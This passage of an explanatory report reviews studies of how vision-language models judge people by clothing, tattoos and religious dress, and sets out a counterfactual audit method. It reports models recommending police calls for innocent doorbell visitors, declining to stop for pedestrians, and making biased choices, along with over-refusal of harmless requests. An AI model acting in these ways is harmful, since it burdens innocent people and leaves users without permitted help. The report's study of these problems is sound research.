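In a test on 169 staged clips, the model caught 51 of 86 thefts and raised 6 false alarms in 83 normal clips. About 89% of its alerts were correct, but only because about half the clips showed a theft. If 1% of the shoppers that the screening software passed to the model were stealing, only about 8% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates. A live system might do better because, according to Yagersew, it should catch more thefts by choosing frames around the suspicious movement.

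Paza obscures faces, which protects privacy but leaves a vest or a headscarf visible. Loose clothing could also matter because it can hide an item or make an innocent hand movement harder to interpret. A tester would need to compare a loose religious garment with an equally loose coat to separate this practical effect from prejudice. Yagersew's results don't include this comparison.

Yagersew reports that Veesion, the market leader, already serves more than 5,000 stores in over 50 countries. Its model is trained specifically to recognize gestures associated with theft, so results for general-purpose multimodal models may not apply to it.

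### Recommending the police without affirming a crime

Real doorbell footage gives a better idea of how models behave when deciding whether to act. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had shared online in 2019. Each showed one person near a home. Paid annotators recorded the person's activity, gender and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. About 39% of the videos showed a theft, break-in or attempted break-in.

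The team gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In separate requests, they asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. They repeated each request three times, which produced 2,784 responses per model to each question. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are not a guide to current products.

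Gemini never said that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Recommended police when there was no crime | Recommended police when there was a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 12% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 43% | 47% |

The GPT-4 figures exclude refusals, which made up 81% of the model's responses to the police question, so they describe an unusual subset of the videos.

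The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a homeowner can sensibly call the police about something suspicious without being sure it is a crime. But that doesn't explain why Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40% of the videos that showed no crime, or why Claude's rate was almost the same with or without a crime.

Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police more often for some apparently ordinary activities than for some break-ins. Gemini did so in 65% of responses about people who came to the door and left immediately, compared with 57% for home break-ins. Claude did so in 47% of responses about people who talked to a resident, compared with 42% for vehicle break-ins. For all three models, night raised the chance of a police recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points, after adjustment for activity and other factors.

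This means a camera maker can't judge a model only by how cautiously it describes people. Testing Gemini only on whether it could see a crime would have turned up no accusations.

Jain and colleagues also looked for bias using a linear regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the recommendation while holding the other recorded factors constant. Skin tone had no significant effect on GPT-4's or Claude's recommendations. Gemini was about 6 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police on people with darker skin, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers, such as "it depends", in those cases.

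The neighborhood mattered more, although the prompts didn't mention it. When a neighborhood's share of White residents was 10 percentage points higher, GPT-4 recommended calling the police about 3 percentage points less often, and Gemini 1.6 points less often. The estimate for Claude was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The models must have responded to something in the footage that differed between neighborhoods, such as the houses, the streets or the people's clothes.

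The annotators did not record clothing, so the study can't show how much it mattered. The recorded factors explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in the models' recommendations. Clothing might account for some of the rest, along with facial expressions, objects and chance.

The written answers do mention clothes. GPT-4 advised against calling the police in one answer and pointed to a high-visibility vest and a clipboard or handheld device as signs that the person was at work. Gemini recommended calling the police about someone in a hoodie and sunglasses who was trying to open a door at night, though the attempt to open the door would have been reason enough. "High visibility vest" was relatively more common in GPT-4's answers about majority-White neighborhoods, while "dressed in dark clothing" was more common in Claude's answers about other neighborhoods.

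The neighborhood may therefore have affected the recommendation partly through clothing. But the prompt asked for a yes or no first and a reason second, so a model's mention of a hoodie doesn't prove that the hoodie changed its answer. To test that, someone would have to edit the hoodie out and ask again.

### Stopping for pedestrians

A driving system has to make a decision every time a pedestrian steps off a curb. Some researchers want to use general-purpose models to help with these decisions because the models have broad knowledge of unusual situations. Yoldas and colleagues tested whether such models treat some pedestrians differently, as human drivers do. They cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than White pedestrians for drivers to yield.

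They used two designs. For text-only models, they added one personal characteristic, such as a religion or disability, to descriptions of 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The rest of each description stayed the same, so any difference in the model's decisions must come from the added words.

Religion had very little effect on GPT-4o, the largest model tested. It stopped for pedestrians labeled Muslim, Christian or Sikh about half a percentage point less often than for those labeled Jewish, a difference of roughly 16 scenes out of 3,157. The label "Christian" had a similar effect to the other two, so the difference is hard to interpret as hostility toward religious minorities. The test also used written labels such as "Sikh", so its results may not apply to pictures of religious clothing such as turbans.

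Disability produced much larger differences. Qwen-3 stopped in only 10% of scenes when the description called the pedestrian "paralysed". This may partly reflect confusion about how a paralyzed person could be walking into the road, but a car that drove on when confused would still be dangerous.

The other design used photographs. It is hard to find two pictures of the same street, from the same camera position, that differ only in the pedestrian's identity, so the team started with 23,812 photographs, each with one labeled pedestrian. For each model, they selected the scenes in which it classified the pedestrian as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop for the person to cross safely. They then asked the model whether the car should stop, and separately asked it to classify the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics.

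Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35% of pedestrians it classified as female and 28% of those it classified as male. Qwen-2.5-VL did so for 7% of people it classified as having fair white skin and 0% of those it classified as having dark skin. A bigger problem than these gaps between groups is that the models usually chose not to stop in scenes where they had just indicated that stopping was necessary. The median stopping rate across groups ranged from 1% for LLaVA-NeXT to 30% for Qwen-3-VL.

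The team also found differences by religion in this design, but the model inferred each person's religion, so the researchers didn't control it. A model might label someone Muslim because of a headscarf, skin color or the look of the street, and any of these could also affect its decision to stop. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence the results and that the text design is more robust.

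GPT-4o refused to guess personal characteristics from the photographs, so the team had to leave it out of this part. People who want models to decline such judgments would welcome the refusal, but it also prevented researchers from using this method to check whether the model's driving decisions were fair.

None of these models was driving a car, and yielding isn't a risk judgment. It's also unclear whether a threat stereotype would make a model more or less likely to yield. A model that associated bikers with danger might drive on to avoid one, or stop in case he behaved unpredictably.

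In a 2022 experiment, Andrew Hundt and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated robot arm that used CLIP. They gave it blocks with faces on them and told it, for example, to pack the "criminal" block in a box. The arm picked blocks showing Black men more often than blocks showing White men. This is more direct evidence than a word list, because the association determined which block the arm moved, but the blocks showed faces rather than clothing.

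### Choosing between people

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *VIGNETTE* that a model's opinion of someone doesn't reliably predict its decisions about them, so developers can't rely on testing opinions alone. They generated pictures of people with about 160 identities, including religions, nationalities, occupations and physical traits, and combined them into more than 30 million side-by-side pairs. They then tested three open models with up to 11 billion parameters.

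For traits, a model received two portraits and had to say who was, for example, honest or dishonest. The researchers calculated

polarity = % of pairs chosen for the favorable word − % chosen for the unfavorable word

If models chose tattooed people as honest in 40% of pairs and as dishonest in 55%, the polarity would be −15. For decisions, both people were doing the same activity, and the model had to choose one for a role, as in "Who should I hire as a cook?"

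Tattooed people scored low on morality and sociability. That fits the crime-related words that Howard and colleagues found, but the models wouldn't necessarily refuse to hire them. The models strongly stereotyped people labeled Black, Moroccan or Nepali, yet often chose them for roles. They viewed college students favorably but seldom picked them. Raj and colleagues conclude that trait scores alone can't predict discriminatory choices.

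The trait and decision tests used different pictures, which may be part of the explanation. A portrait shows little besides appearance, whereas a picture of someone cooking includes some evidence that the person can cook. A stereotype may have less influence when there is more relevant evidence, such as footage showing that the man at the door is holding a parcel.

The answer options also named the identities. When the team replaced those names with "the left person" and "the right person" in a smaller test, some groups' results changed sharply or reversed, so the original results partly reflect the words in the options. Nor do the results establish how a turban affects selection, because Raj and colleagues list Sikhs among the people chosen more often in one passage and among those rarely chosen in others.

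The team ran a small test of newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and again found uneven choices. The test used only 100 pairs of people cooking, so each identity can have appeared only a few times, and the results for any one identity could easily be due to chance.

Text-only agents can show a similar gap between their answers and their decisions. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found little bias when they asked models directly about groups, but larger differences when the models made decisions while playing members of those groups.

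Clothing plays a more visible part in the hiring decisions studied in *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 100 synthetic pictures of job candidates and used an image editor to make each one more appealing to an employer. A judging model compared versions and gave reasons for its choices, other software turned that feedback into new editing instructions, and the process repeated for up to 30 rounds. Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then chose between the original and edited pictures.

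The winning edits replaced casual, athletic, traditional or military clothing with suits, blazers and ties. They also moved people into offices, cropped full-body pictures to head and shoulders, and added smiles. Across four tasks, involving hiring, products, houses and hotels, original pictures won 22% to 34% of their comparisons, depending on the model and editing method. The final edited versions won 65% to 76%.

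Human participants had similar preferences, choosing the original pictures in 14% to 19% of comparisons in the hiring task and the final versions in 68% to 73%. A model that chooses the candidate in a suit may therefore be reproducing a common human preference, but that doesn't justify using the preference to hire a programmer.

The experiment shows that presentation can change who gets picked, but not how much of the change came from clothes. Cherep and colleagues combined the winning changes into a single instruction, which worked slightly better for job candidates than the repeated edits. That supports the view that the changes caused the preference, but the instruction included the office and the smile as well as the suit. The editor may also have altered some candidates' apparent identities. When people tried to match the original and final pictures, both raters failed on 10 of the 100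 candidates.

The finding about "traditional" clothing needs closer testing, because an applicant in a tracksuit can borrow a blazer for a photograph, but one in religious dress may be unwilling to and would lose out if a hiring agent favored blazers. Cherep and colleagues also edited both pictures to make their presentation more alike before the model chose, which reduced the polished version's advantage but did not eliminate it.

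In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) propose a cleaner design for agents that work with text. They write case files for content moderation, lending, refugee claims and hiring in which the evidence could reasonably support either decision, and change only a name, an identity word or a description of attire. They say in their draft that the numbers in a main results table are placeholders, so the paper is useful mainly for its design.

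The design's main measure can show a gap where there is no bias, because it averages the size of the difference between paired scores and ignores the direction. Suppose a model randomly scores each file 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, whatever the applicant wears. Half the pairs will differ by 0.2 and the rest will match, which produces an apparent gap of 10 percentage points. The signed difference, which Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report, would average zero.

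## How to test a model for this bias

An auditor can test a doorbell model for bias against bikers by showing it the same visitor once in a plain jacket and once in a biker vest, and counting how often its answer changes. Studies of race and gender already use most parts of this method. The hardest part is making the vest the only difference between the two pictures. The auditor also has to avoid questions that prompt judgments the model wouldn't otherwise make.

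### Choosing the clothes

The test needs a third picture of each person, wearing something as noticeable as the biker vest but unrelated to bikers, such as a high-visibility vest. If the biker vest raises the threat score, the model may associate bikers with danger, or it may react to any conspicuous garment. The third picture can help to separate these explanations.

| Marker | Control | What the control may signal |
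|---|---|---|
| Biker vest with patches | High-visibility vest | The person is working |
| Hijab | Winter scarf over the hair, in the same color | The weather is cold |
| Turban | Thick wool hat | The weather is cold |
| Tattooed forearm | Tight patterned sleeve | The person plays a sport |

No control is completely neutral. In one of the answers that Jain and colleagues collected, GPT-4 cited a high-visibility vest as a sign that someone was at work, so using this vest as a control may lower the threat score. Suppose a man scores 5 in a plain jacket, 6.5 in the biker vest and 4 in the high-visibility vest. The biker vest adds 1.5 points compared with the jacket and 2.5 compared with the high-visibility vest, but the extra point comes from the high-visibility vest lowering the score. An auditor should therefore report both comparisons. Adding a plain leather vest as a fourth outfit would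 show how much of the effect comes from the club patches.

### Adding conduct, race and gender

Each outfit should appear with harmless, ambiguous and threatening conduct. For example, a visitor could ring the bell and wait, look through the window beside the door, or pry at the lock with a crowbar. The outfit will probably matter most in the ambiguous case, since the crowbar should trigger an alert whatever the person is wearing.

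Research on people supports this expectation. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites a finding that people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black than when he was White. If clothing has a similar effect on models, a model may interpret the man in the jacket as looking for the homeowner and the man in the vest as planning a burglary.

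The crowbar pictures are still necessary, because a model that never sends an alert would show no marker effect but would also ignore burglars.

The auditor should include people of different races and genders too, since a vest may affect judgments of some groups more than others. Clothing can also change the race an observer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which people were more likely to categorize someone as White when the person wore high-status clothes and as Black when the person wore low-status ones. An auditor could check for this by asking people to label the race of the person in each picture. If the labels change when the vest is added, part of the marker effect may come from perceived race.

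Three outfits, three kinds of conduct, two races and two genders make 36 combinations. The auditor can start with fewer, but dropping the ambiguous conduct would probably remove the most informative comparison.

### Making the pictures

The most useful precedent changed people's faces and kept their clothes the same. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. The researchers had an image editor produce ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. They instructed it to preserve the clothing, pose, background, lighting, expression and approximate age.

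To test the effect of a vest, an auditor can reverse that instruction. The editor should change only the garment on the torso and preserve the face, expression, facial hair, skin tone, hairstyle, pose and background. Chen and colleagues allowed small changes to hair and accessories when a new face required them, but a new vest doesn't require those changes.

An image generator told to add only a vest may also add a beard or a scowl, because it has learned to associate them with the vest. Chen and colleagues told their editor not to change the person's expression, but in 12.1% of the edited pictures the expression differed from the most common one for that photograph. They sorted expressions only into smiling, neutral and serious, so they could have missed a serious face that became slightly more hostile.

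Excluding the pictures with changed expressions made little difference to the results on perceived safety. The results with and without those pictures had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the groups came out in exactly the same order. This is reassuring about edits to race and gender, but less so about adding a biker vest, which may make an image generator much more likely to add a scowl.

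In a clothing audit, the auditor can edit the garment and then paste the original pixels back over everything else, so that the face is identical in both pictures. Chen and colleagues didn't have this option. The auditor should also edit the plain jacket with the same tool, for example by changing it into a different plain jacket. Otherwise, the model might react to traces of editing that appear only in the vest picture.

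An auditor shouldn't rely on a single image editor. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different editor, the overall spread of answers was similar, but the direction of the gaps was less stable. Gemini's salary estimates favored the same gender with both editors in only half of the occupations, about what one would expect by chance. The check used only 12 source photographs, so it can't show which editor was more accurate.

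Researchers could photograph volunteers in both outfits instead of using generated images. A vest is much easier to vary this way than race or gender, though the photographer would have to keep the pose, light and expression the same.

### Checking the rest of the picture

Features unrelated to the marker can distort a bias score. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, by Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, examined four collections of real photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in a picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, and classifiers given the picture with the person blacked out did so 58% to 66% of the time. Both results are above the 50% expected by chance.

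The team then altered the photographs and again measured bias as the gap between how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the gap for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by about 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% in one collection. After one set of alterations, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased.

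These percentages can make small changes look dramatic, since a gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 2.66 has changed by 166%. The change in rankings is more worrying, because a company might use such a ranking to choose a model.

Hirota and colleagues studied collections in which men and women appeared in different photographs, with different objects around them. The problem is smaller in a counterfactual pair, where both images have the same background, so the background can't create a difference by itself. It can still make the marker effect larger or smaller. For example, a model may react more strongly to a biker vest on a dark street than on a sunny porch. An auditor should use many scenes and repeat the test with blurred backgrounds and shifted colors.

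Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting this sensitivity beside the bias score. They also suggest combining the two:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

Here α sets how much sensitivity counts. They regard a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. But the formula gives the first model a better score only if α is greater than 2. Reporting bias and sensitivity separately avoids hiding the choice of α.

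Their classifier test can also detect flaws in edited pictures. An auditor could black out each person's torso and train a classifier to predict whether the hidden garment was a jacket or a biker vest. If the classifier did better than chance on new pictures, the editing must have changed something besides the garment.

### Recording four kinds of answer

The auditor should ask the model for a description, a trait, a score and an action, because it may show bias in one but not in another.

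| Output | Request | What to compare within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe what the camera shows | Claims the picture doesn't support, such as "gang member" |
| Trait | Give an impression of the visitor | Words such as "threatening" or "untrustworthy" |
| Score | Rate the threat from 0 to 10 | The difference in points |
| Action | The product's own instruction, with the option to send an alert | Whether the alert changes |

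The auditor should start a new conversation for each request, because a model that has just called someone a gang member may give a high threat score as a result. The auditor should then repeat the test with the exact sequence of requests the product uses, since one answer may influence the next there too.

A test should record refusals as a separate category, because discarding them can change which people the results describe. Chen and colleagues discarded 35% of the comparisons in their question about perceived safety, the highest rate of their three questions. Across the study, most discarded comparisons were refusals, and the rest were answers that changed when the two pictures swapped places. On the safety question, the share of comparisons they kept differed by about 11% between races.

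Suppose a model sends alerts for 6 of 100 visitors in jackets and refuses to judge none of them. For the same visitors in vests, it sends 6 alerts and refuses 40 times. The result depends on how the auditor counts the refusals:

- Leaving them out gives alert rates of 6% for jackets and 10% for vests.
- Counting them as "no alert" gives 6% for both.
- Counting them as alerts gives 6% and 46%.

In the main result, the auditor should treat a refusal the way the product does. The auditor should also publish the refusal rates, so that anyone building a different product can recalculate the result.

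### Questions that create the answer

A model may make judgments in a test that it wouldn't make unprompted in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues asked models to imagine needing directions in the street, and the models had to choose which of two people they would feel more comfortable approaching. The versions of each photograph showed the same clothes and background, so this is a well-controlled test of how faces affect perceived safety. The models tended to choose the women.

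But the instruction also told models to approximate how people might judge others, even if those judgments reflected stereotypes. A model could follow it by accurately reporting a common prejudice. That answer would show that the model knows the stereotype, but not that it would apply the stereotype when deciding whether to alert a homeowner. An auditor who reuses this method for vests should remove that part of the instruction.

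Forced choices can also exaggerate small preferences. If a model judges one man slightly more threatening than another, it may choose him every time, just as it would if the difference were large. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 or allowing the answer "no difference" would show how large the difference is.

Asking only direct questions can miss bias. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit tasks, which ask for a judgment about a person, with implicit ones, such as describing a picture. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 refused to answer multiple-choice questions about people's income, education, politics and religion, and the study counted refusals as unbiased. But when the same models described the same 700 photographs, their word choices differed by the race and gender of the people pictured.

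Some of those differences probably came from accurate descriptions of clothes. For example, "hijab" was one of the words that distinguished descriptions of women from those of men. An auditor therefore needs to separate words for visible clothing from unsupported claims about the wearer. The people who classify the descriptions shouldn't know which outfit each one refers to, so someone should first replace words such as "leather vest" with "garment".

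Testers can also ask the same questions without a picture. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with several older benchmarks in *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*. On one benchmark, PATA, models performed as well or better without the images, so it was mostly testing how they responded to the text. If a doorbell model gives a threat score of 7 with no picture, the instruction is probably raising the score.

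Finally, the auditor has to define a harmful answer before the test begins. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, found that models applied "harmful" labels much less often to people wearing face masks. But those labels were all animals (various primates, pigs and cockroaches), so the study doesn't show whether masks made people look more threatening to the models.

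### Calculating the marker effect

For threat scores, the auditor averages the marker effect over all the pairs with the same conduct, race and gender, then does the same for the high-visibility vest. For alerts, the calculation uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

marker effect = (pairs with an alert only in the vest − pairs with an alert only in the jacket) / all pairs

If the vest adds an alert in 4% of pairs and removes one in 1%, the marker effect is 3 percentage points. The results should include both percentages, because an effect of zero could mean that the vest never changed a decision, or that it added alerts in 10% of pairs and removed them in another 10%.

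Effects can also cancel out across groups, as they did for men and women with piercings in Kolli and colleagues' study, so the results need a separate number for each race and gender.

Models can also give different answers to the same question about the same picture. The auditor should submit some plain-jacket pictures twice and count how often the decision changes. If it changes in 5% of these repeats, a different decision in about 5% of jacket-vest pairs is no evidence that the vest mattered, unless most of those differences are in the same direction.

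### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on how often the vest changes a decision. Let p₁ be the share of pairs in which it adds an alert and p₂ the share in which it removes one. A standard formula for paired yes-or-no results gives the number of pairs:

n = [1.96 √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.84 √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that about 5% of audits would report an effect if none existed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that 80% of audits would detect an effect of this size if it were real. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.01, the calculation is:

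n = (1.96 × 0.2236 + 0.84 × 0.2216)² / 0.0009 ≈ 434

In a typical audit of that size, the vest would add about 17 alerts and remove about 4. If additions and removals were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The other 413 or so pairs, in which the decision stayed the same, don't affect this comparison.

Smaller effects require more pairs. If the vest added alerts in 2% of pairs and removed them in 0.5%, the auditor would need about 870. Random changes also increase the number needed. If the vest added alerts in 9% of pairs and removed them in 6%, the marker effect would still be 3 points, but the auditor would need about 1,300 pairs to detect it.

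The auditor needs 434 pairs for each group that requires a separate answer. With 434 scenes and all 36 combinations of outfit, conduct, race and gender, the full audit would need 15,624 pictures. Kolli and colleagues showed their models almost exactly that many, so the audit is feasible. To show that the effect differs between two groups, for instance that it is 3 points for Black men and zero for White men, the auditor would need about 860 pairs for each group.

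The pairs also have to be reasonably independent. Making 434 pairs from 48 photographs would provide less information than using 434 different scenes, because pairs from one photograph share a pose, a background and much else. A common correction divides the number of pairs by

1 + (pairs per photograph − 1) × correlation

If results for pairs from the same photograph had a correlation of 0.2, the 434 pairs, at about nine per photograph, would provide only as much information as about 166 independent pairs. To account for this, Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of source photographs, keeping each photograph's pairs together. They recalculated the results for each set and used the variation between sets to estimate the uncertainty.

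An auditor should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as alerts for ambiguous conduct. Three kinds of conduct and four groups produce 12 results. If the vest had no effect and the results were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level.

### Can an auditor swap one part of a person?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea behind counterfactual tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is a system of social meanings that affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so a researcher can't change race while leaving everything else the same. For example, two applicants of different races with identical high school diplomas may not look equally qualified to an employer who assumes that Black students attended worse schools.

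She gives a similar example involving clothes. If a man and a woman apply for a job with the same résumé and in the same skirt, they haven't presented themselves in the same way, because a skirt means something different on a man. The experiment can't show whether an employer who rejects the man has discriminated against him, because that depends on what people think workplaces should expect of men and women.

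Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a related problem for AI in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, using the claim that a woman named Nora would have been admitted to a school if she had not been Latina. Evaluating this claim requires deciding what being Latina consists of and which facts about Nora would stay the same. Different decisions can give different answers, so Kasirzadeh and Smart want researchers to state and defend their choices before running a test.

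In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies that many experiments don't need to change anyone's race. When researchers send out identical résumés with different names, they change a signal of race and observe how employers respond. He uses Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. She argues that people defer to Royals, not to capes. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently, as long as capes reliably signal royalty.

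Much of the original objection doesn't apply to a biker vest. A man can take it off and remain the same man, so the second picture should show him without it. The auditor can test whether the vest changes the threat score without a theory of what a biker is. Claiming that the model is biased against bikers takes more evidence, because the vest is then being used as a signal that the man is a biker. The auditor could test a second signal, such as a motorcycle helmet under the visitor's arm. If the vest and the helmet both raised the score, the model would more likely be reacting to signs of a biker than to leather.

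Auditors still need to decide what to hold constant, the question Kasirzadeh and Smart raise. A biker vest over a dress shirt may look like a costume, while a realistic biker may also have boots, a beard and tattoos. Changing only the vest measures the effect of the vest, while changing all of these features together measures how the model treats people who look like typical bikers, which may matter more to the people being judged. An auditor could reasonably run either test, but shouldn't present the result of one as the result of the other.

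Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer a version of the objection that does apply to removable clothing. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips. Her movements stay the same, but her hat changes what action people see. They see a witch casting a spell if she wears a pointed hat, but a woman talking to herself and moving a branch if she wears a flat one.

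A vest could also change how the model describes what the man looking through the window is doing. If "conduct" means what the model described, then it would not have judged identical conduct differently. But an auditor wants to detect this kind of change, and comparing the descriptions is a good way to find it. Giving the scoring model the same written description of both men would be a mistake, because the test would then miss any bias that entered when the first model described them.

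Religious clothing is harder to treat as something an auditor can simply add or remove. Putting a hijab on a man would not usefully test how a hijab affects judgments of men, for the reason Kohler-Hausmann gives about the skirt. The auditor should compare women of different races instead. Removing the hijab from a photograph of an observant woman also shows her as she might never appear in public. One alternative is to photograph women who sometimes cover their hair and are willing to pose both ways, though they may differ from women who always cover it.

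Even a perfectly matched pair can't show whether a marker's effect is wrong. A high-visibility vest and a hijab might change a score by the same amount, but only the hijab effect would burden people because of their religion. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, as long as people also explain why the two candidates deserved the same treatment. Weinberger thinks the counterfactual is still essential even with that explanation. If a camera flags a man in a biker vest and would also have flagged him in a cardigan, his complaint that it singled him out for the vest is much weaker.

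## Can the bias be trained out without losing real warnings?

Developers can reduce some of this bias, but none of the studies below tested whether a remedy makes a model treat a man the same in a biker vest as in a jacket while still warning about burglars. Most of the studies looked at race and gender bias. They are still useful because several remedies narrowed one gap but made something else worse, such as the share of people a model labeled criminal.

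### Telling the model not to stereotype

The easiest remedy is an extra sentence in the instruction. Howard and colleagues tested five such sentences, adding one at a time to their request for five keywords about a person's characteristics. One, placed before the request, said that no one should judge people by race, gender, age, body type or "other physical characteristics". Another, placed after the request, told the model not to base its judgment on those features.

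The table shows the gap between the most and least toxic answers about a matching set of pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenth of the sets that varied gender and physical characteristics had gaps at least as large as those shown.

| Model | No added sentence | Principle before the request | Order after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
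| LLaVA-13b | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The order roughly halved the gap for three models and barely changed it for BakLLaVA. All five sentences made LLaVA-Gemma worse. It is the smallest of the models, and Howard and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to follow several instructions at once.

The effect also depended on what the model was asked to do. The general principle cut BakLLaVA's gap from 0.49 to 0.19 when the model listed words for someone's personality, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.15 when the model described the picture. A doorbell maker mostly needs descriptions, so a sentence that narrowed the gap in one test could widen it in the product.

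Tattooed people appeared in these pictures, but the team didn't report separate results for them, and none of the five sentences mentioned clothing or religion. Toxicity is also a poor measure of perceived threat. "This gentleman may belong to a gang" is polite, so an instruction that made a model more polite might leave its threat scores unchanged. A doorbell maker could easily test a more specific instruction, such as "Decide whether to alert only from what the person does or is holding. Dress and tattoos are not reasons to alert."

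### Refusing to judge

Liu and colleagues tested how often 16 models decline to judge people by their looks. Their questions included which person was "more likely to become violent or commit a crime" and which should get parole. A model passed if it refused to answer or said that the picture didn't give enough information to decide. The pass rate ranged from 4.5% to 51.3%.

The team also gave the models harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question from someone who had been told to "kill your darlings". Here a model passed by answering. These are some of the results:

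| Model | Declined to judge by appearance | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 51.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 50.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 12.7% | 86.9% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 4.5% | 90.0% |

Liu and colleagues' figures only weakly support the clear trade-off they see between avoiding stereotypes and answering harmless requests. Across all 16 models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. Gemini 3 Pro declined to judge people about as often as Qwen3-VL-8B did, yet answered far more of the harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-8B's low score on harmless requests is itself uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 84.1% for the same model on the same test.

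So a model can probably learn to decline the right questions without becoming useless. But a model that refused everything would score 100% in the first column, and neither column measures whether the model still reports a man with a crowbar, which is what a homeowner cares about most.

A model that declines to answer a question in text may still answer it when shown a picture. Liu and colleagues rewrote each item as a sentence describing the scene and compared the results. Ten of the 13 models tested declined less often with the picture than with the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 48% of the time with the text and 19% with the picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat an image as extra evidence, even when nothing in it bears on the question. A developer who tests refusals only in text could therefore badly overestimate how often a model will decline when given camera images.

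Clothing and tattoos were among the cues in these pictures, but the team reports no separate scores for them. A model could have learned to decline questions about race but still answer questions about which man's tattoos make him look violent.

Models can also refuse requests about some groups more often than others. When shown Howard and colleagues' pictures, GPT-4o refused about five times as often for obese people as for other groups. It refused only 0.7% of requests about tattooed men and 1.4% about tattooed women, so tattoos didn't seem to trigger refusals. Howard and colleagues couldn't see inside the system, but they suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic answers the model had already produced. If so, the extra refusals were a symptom of the bias. They also meant that the service worked less often for pictures of obese people.

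### Hiding the clothes

A developer could instead keep the marker away from the part of the system that decides. Doorbell software could block out the visitor's clothes before the frame reaches the model. Or one model could describe in text what the visitor is doing, and a second could decide from that description alone whether to send an alert.

Covering the clothes in an image may hide real evidence, such as a gun in a waistband. Judging risk from a written description instead avoids this, but the model that writes the description still sees the clothes, which may affect its wording. If it describes a man in a leather vest as "loitering", deleting "leather vest" would leave that loaded word in place.

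People also leave clues to hidden details. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured this problem in California, where prosecutors must make their first charging decision from police reports that omit race, names and skin color. Their tool, bc2, uses a language model to remove these details and others that the state doesn't require it to remove, including hairstyles, eye color, addresses and neighborhoods. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

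To test how well race could still be inferred from the edited reports, the team took 1,445 reports that recorded the arrested person's race. A language model rated the clues to race in each report under headings such as speech, employment, vehicles, and clothing and accessories. A statistical model then used the ratings to predict whether the person was non-White, first with all the clues and then without those that each kind of editing would remove.

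The measure of success is how often the statistical model, given one report about a White person and one about a non-White person from the same county, ranks the second as more likely to involve a non-White person. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Information left in the report | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.1% |
| What remains after the edits the state requires | 70.2% |
| What remains after bc2's edits | 62.7% |
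| Only basics such as the alleged offense and county demographics | 52.9% |

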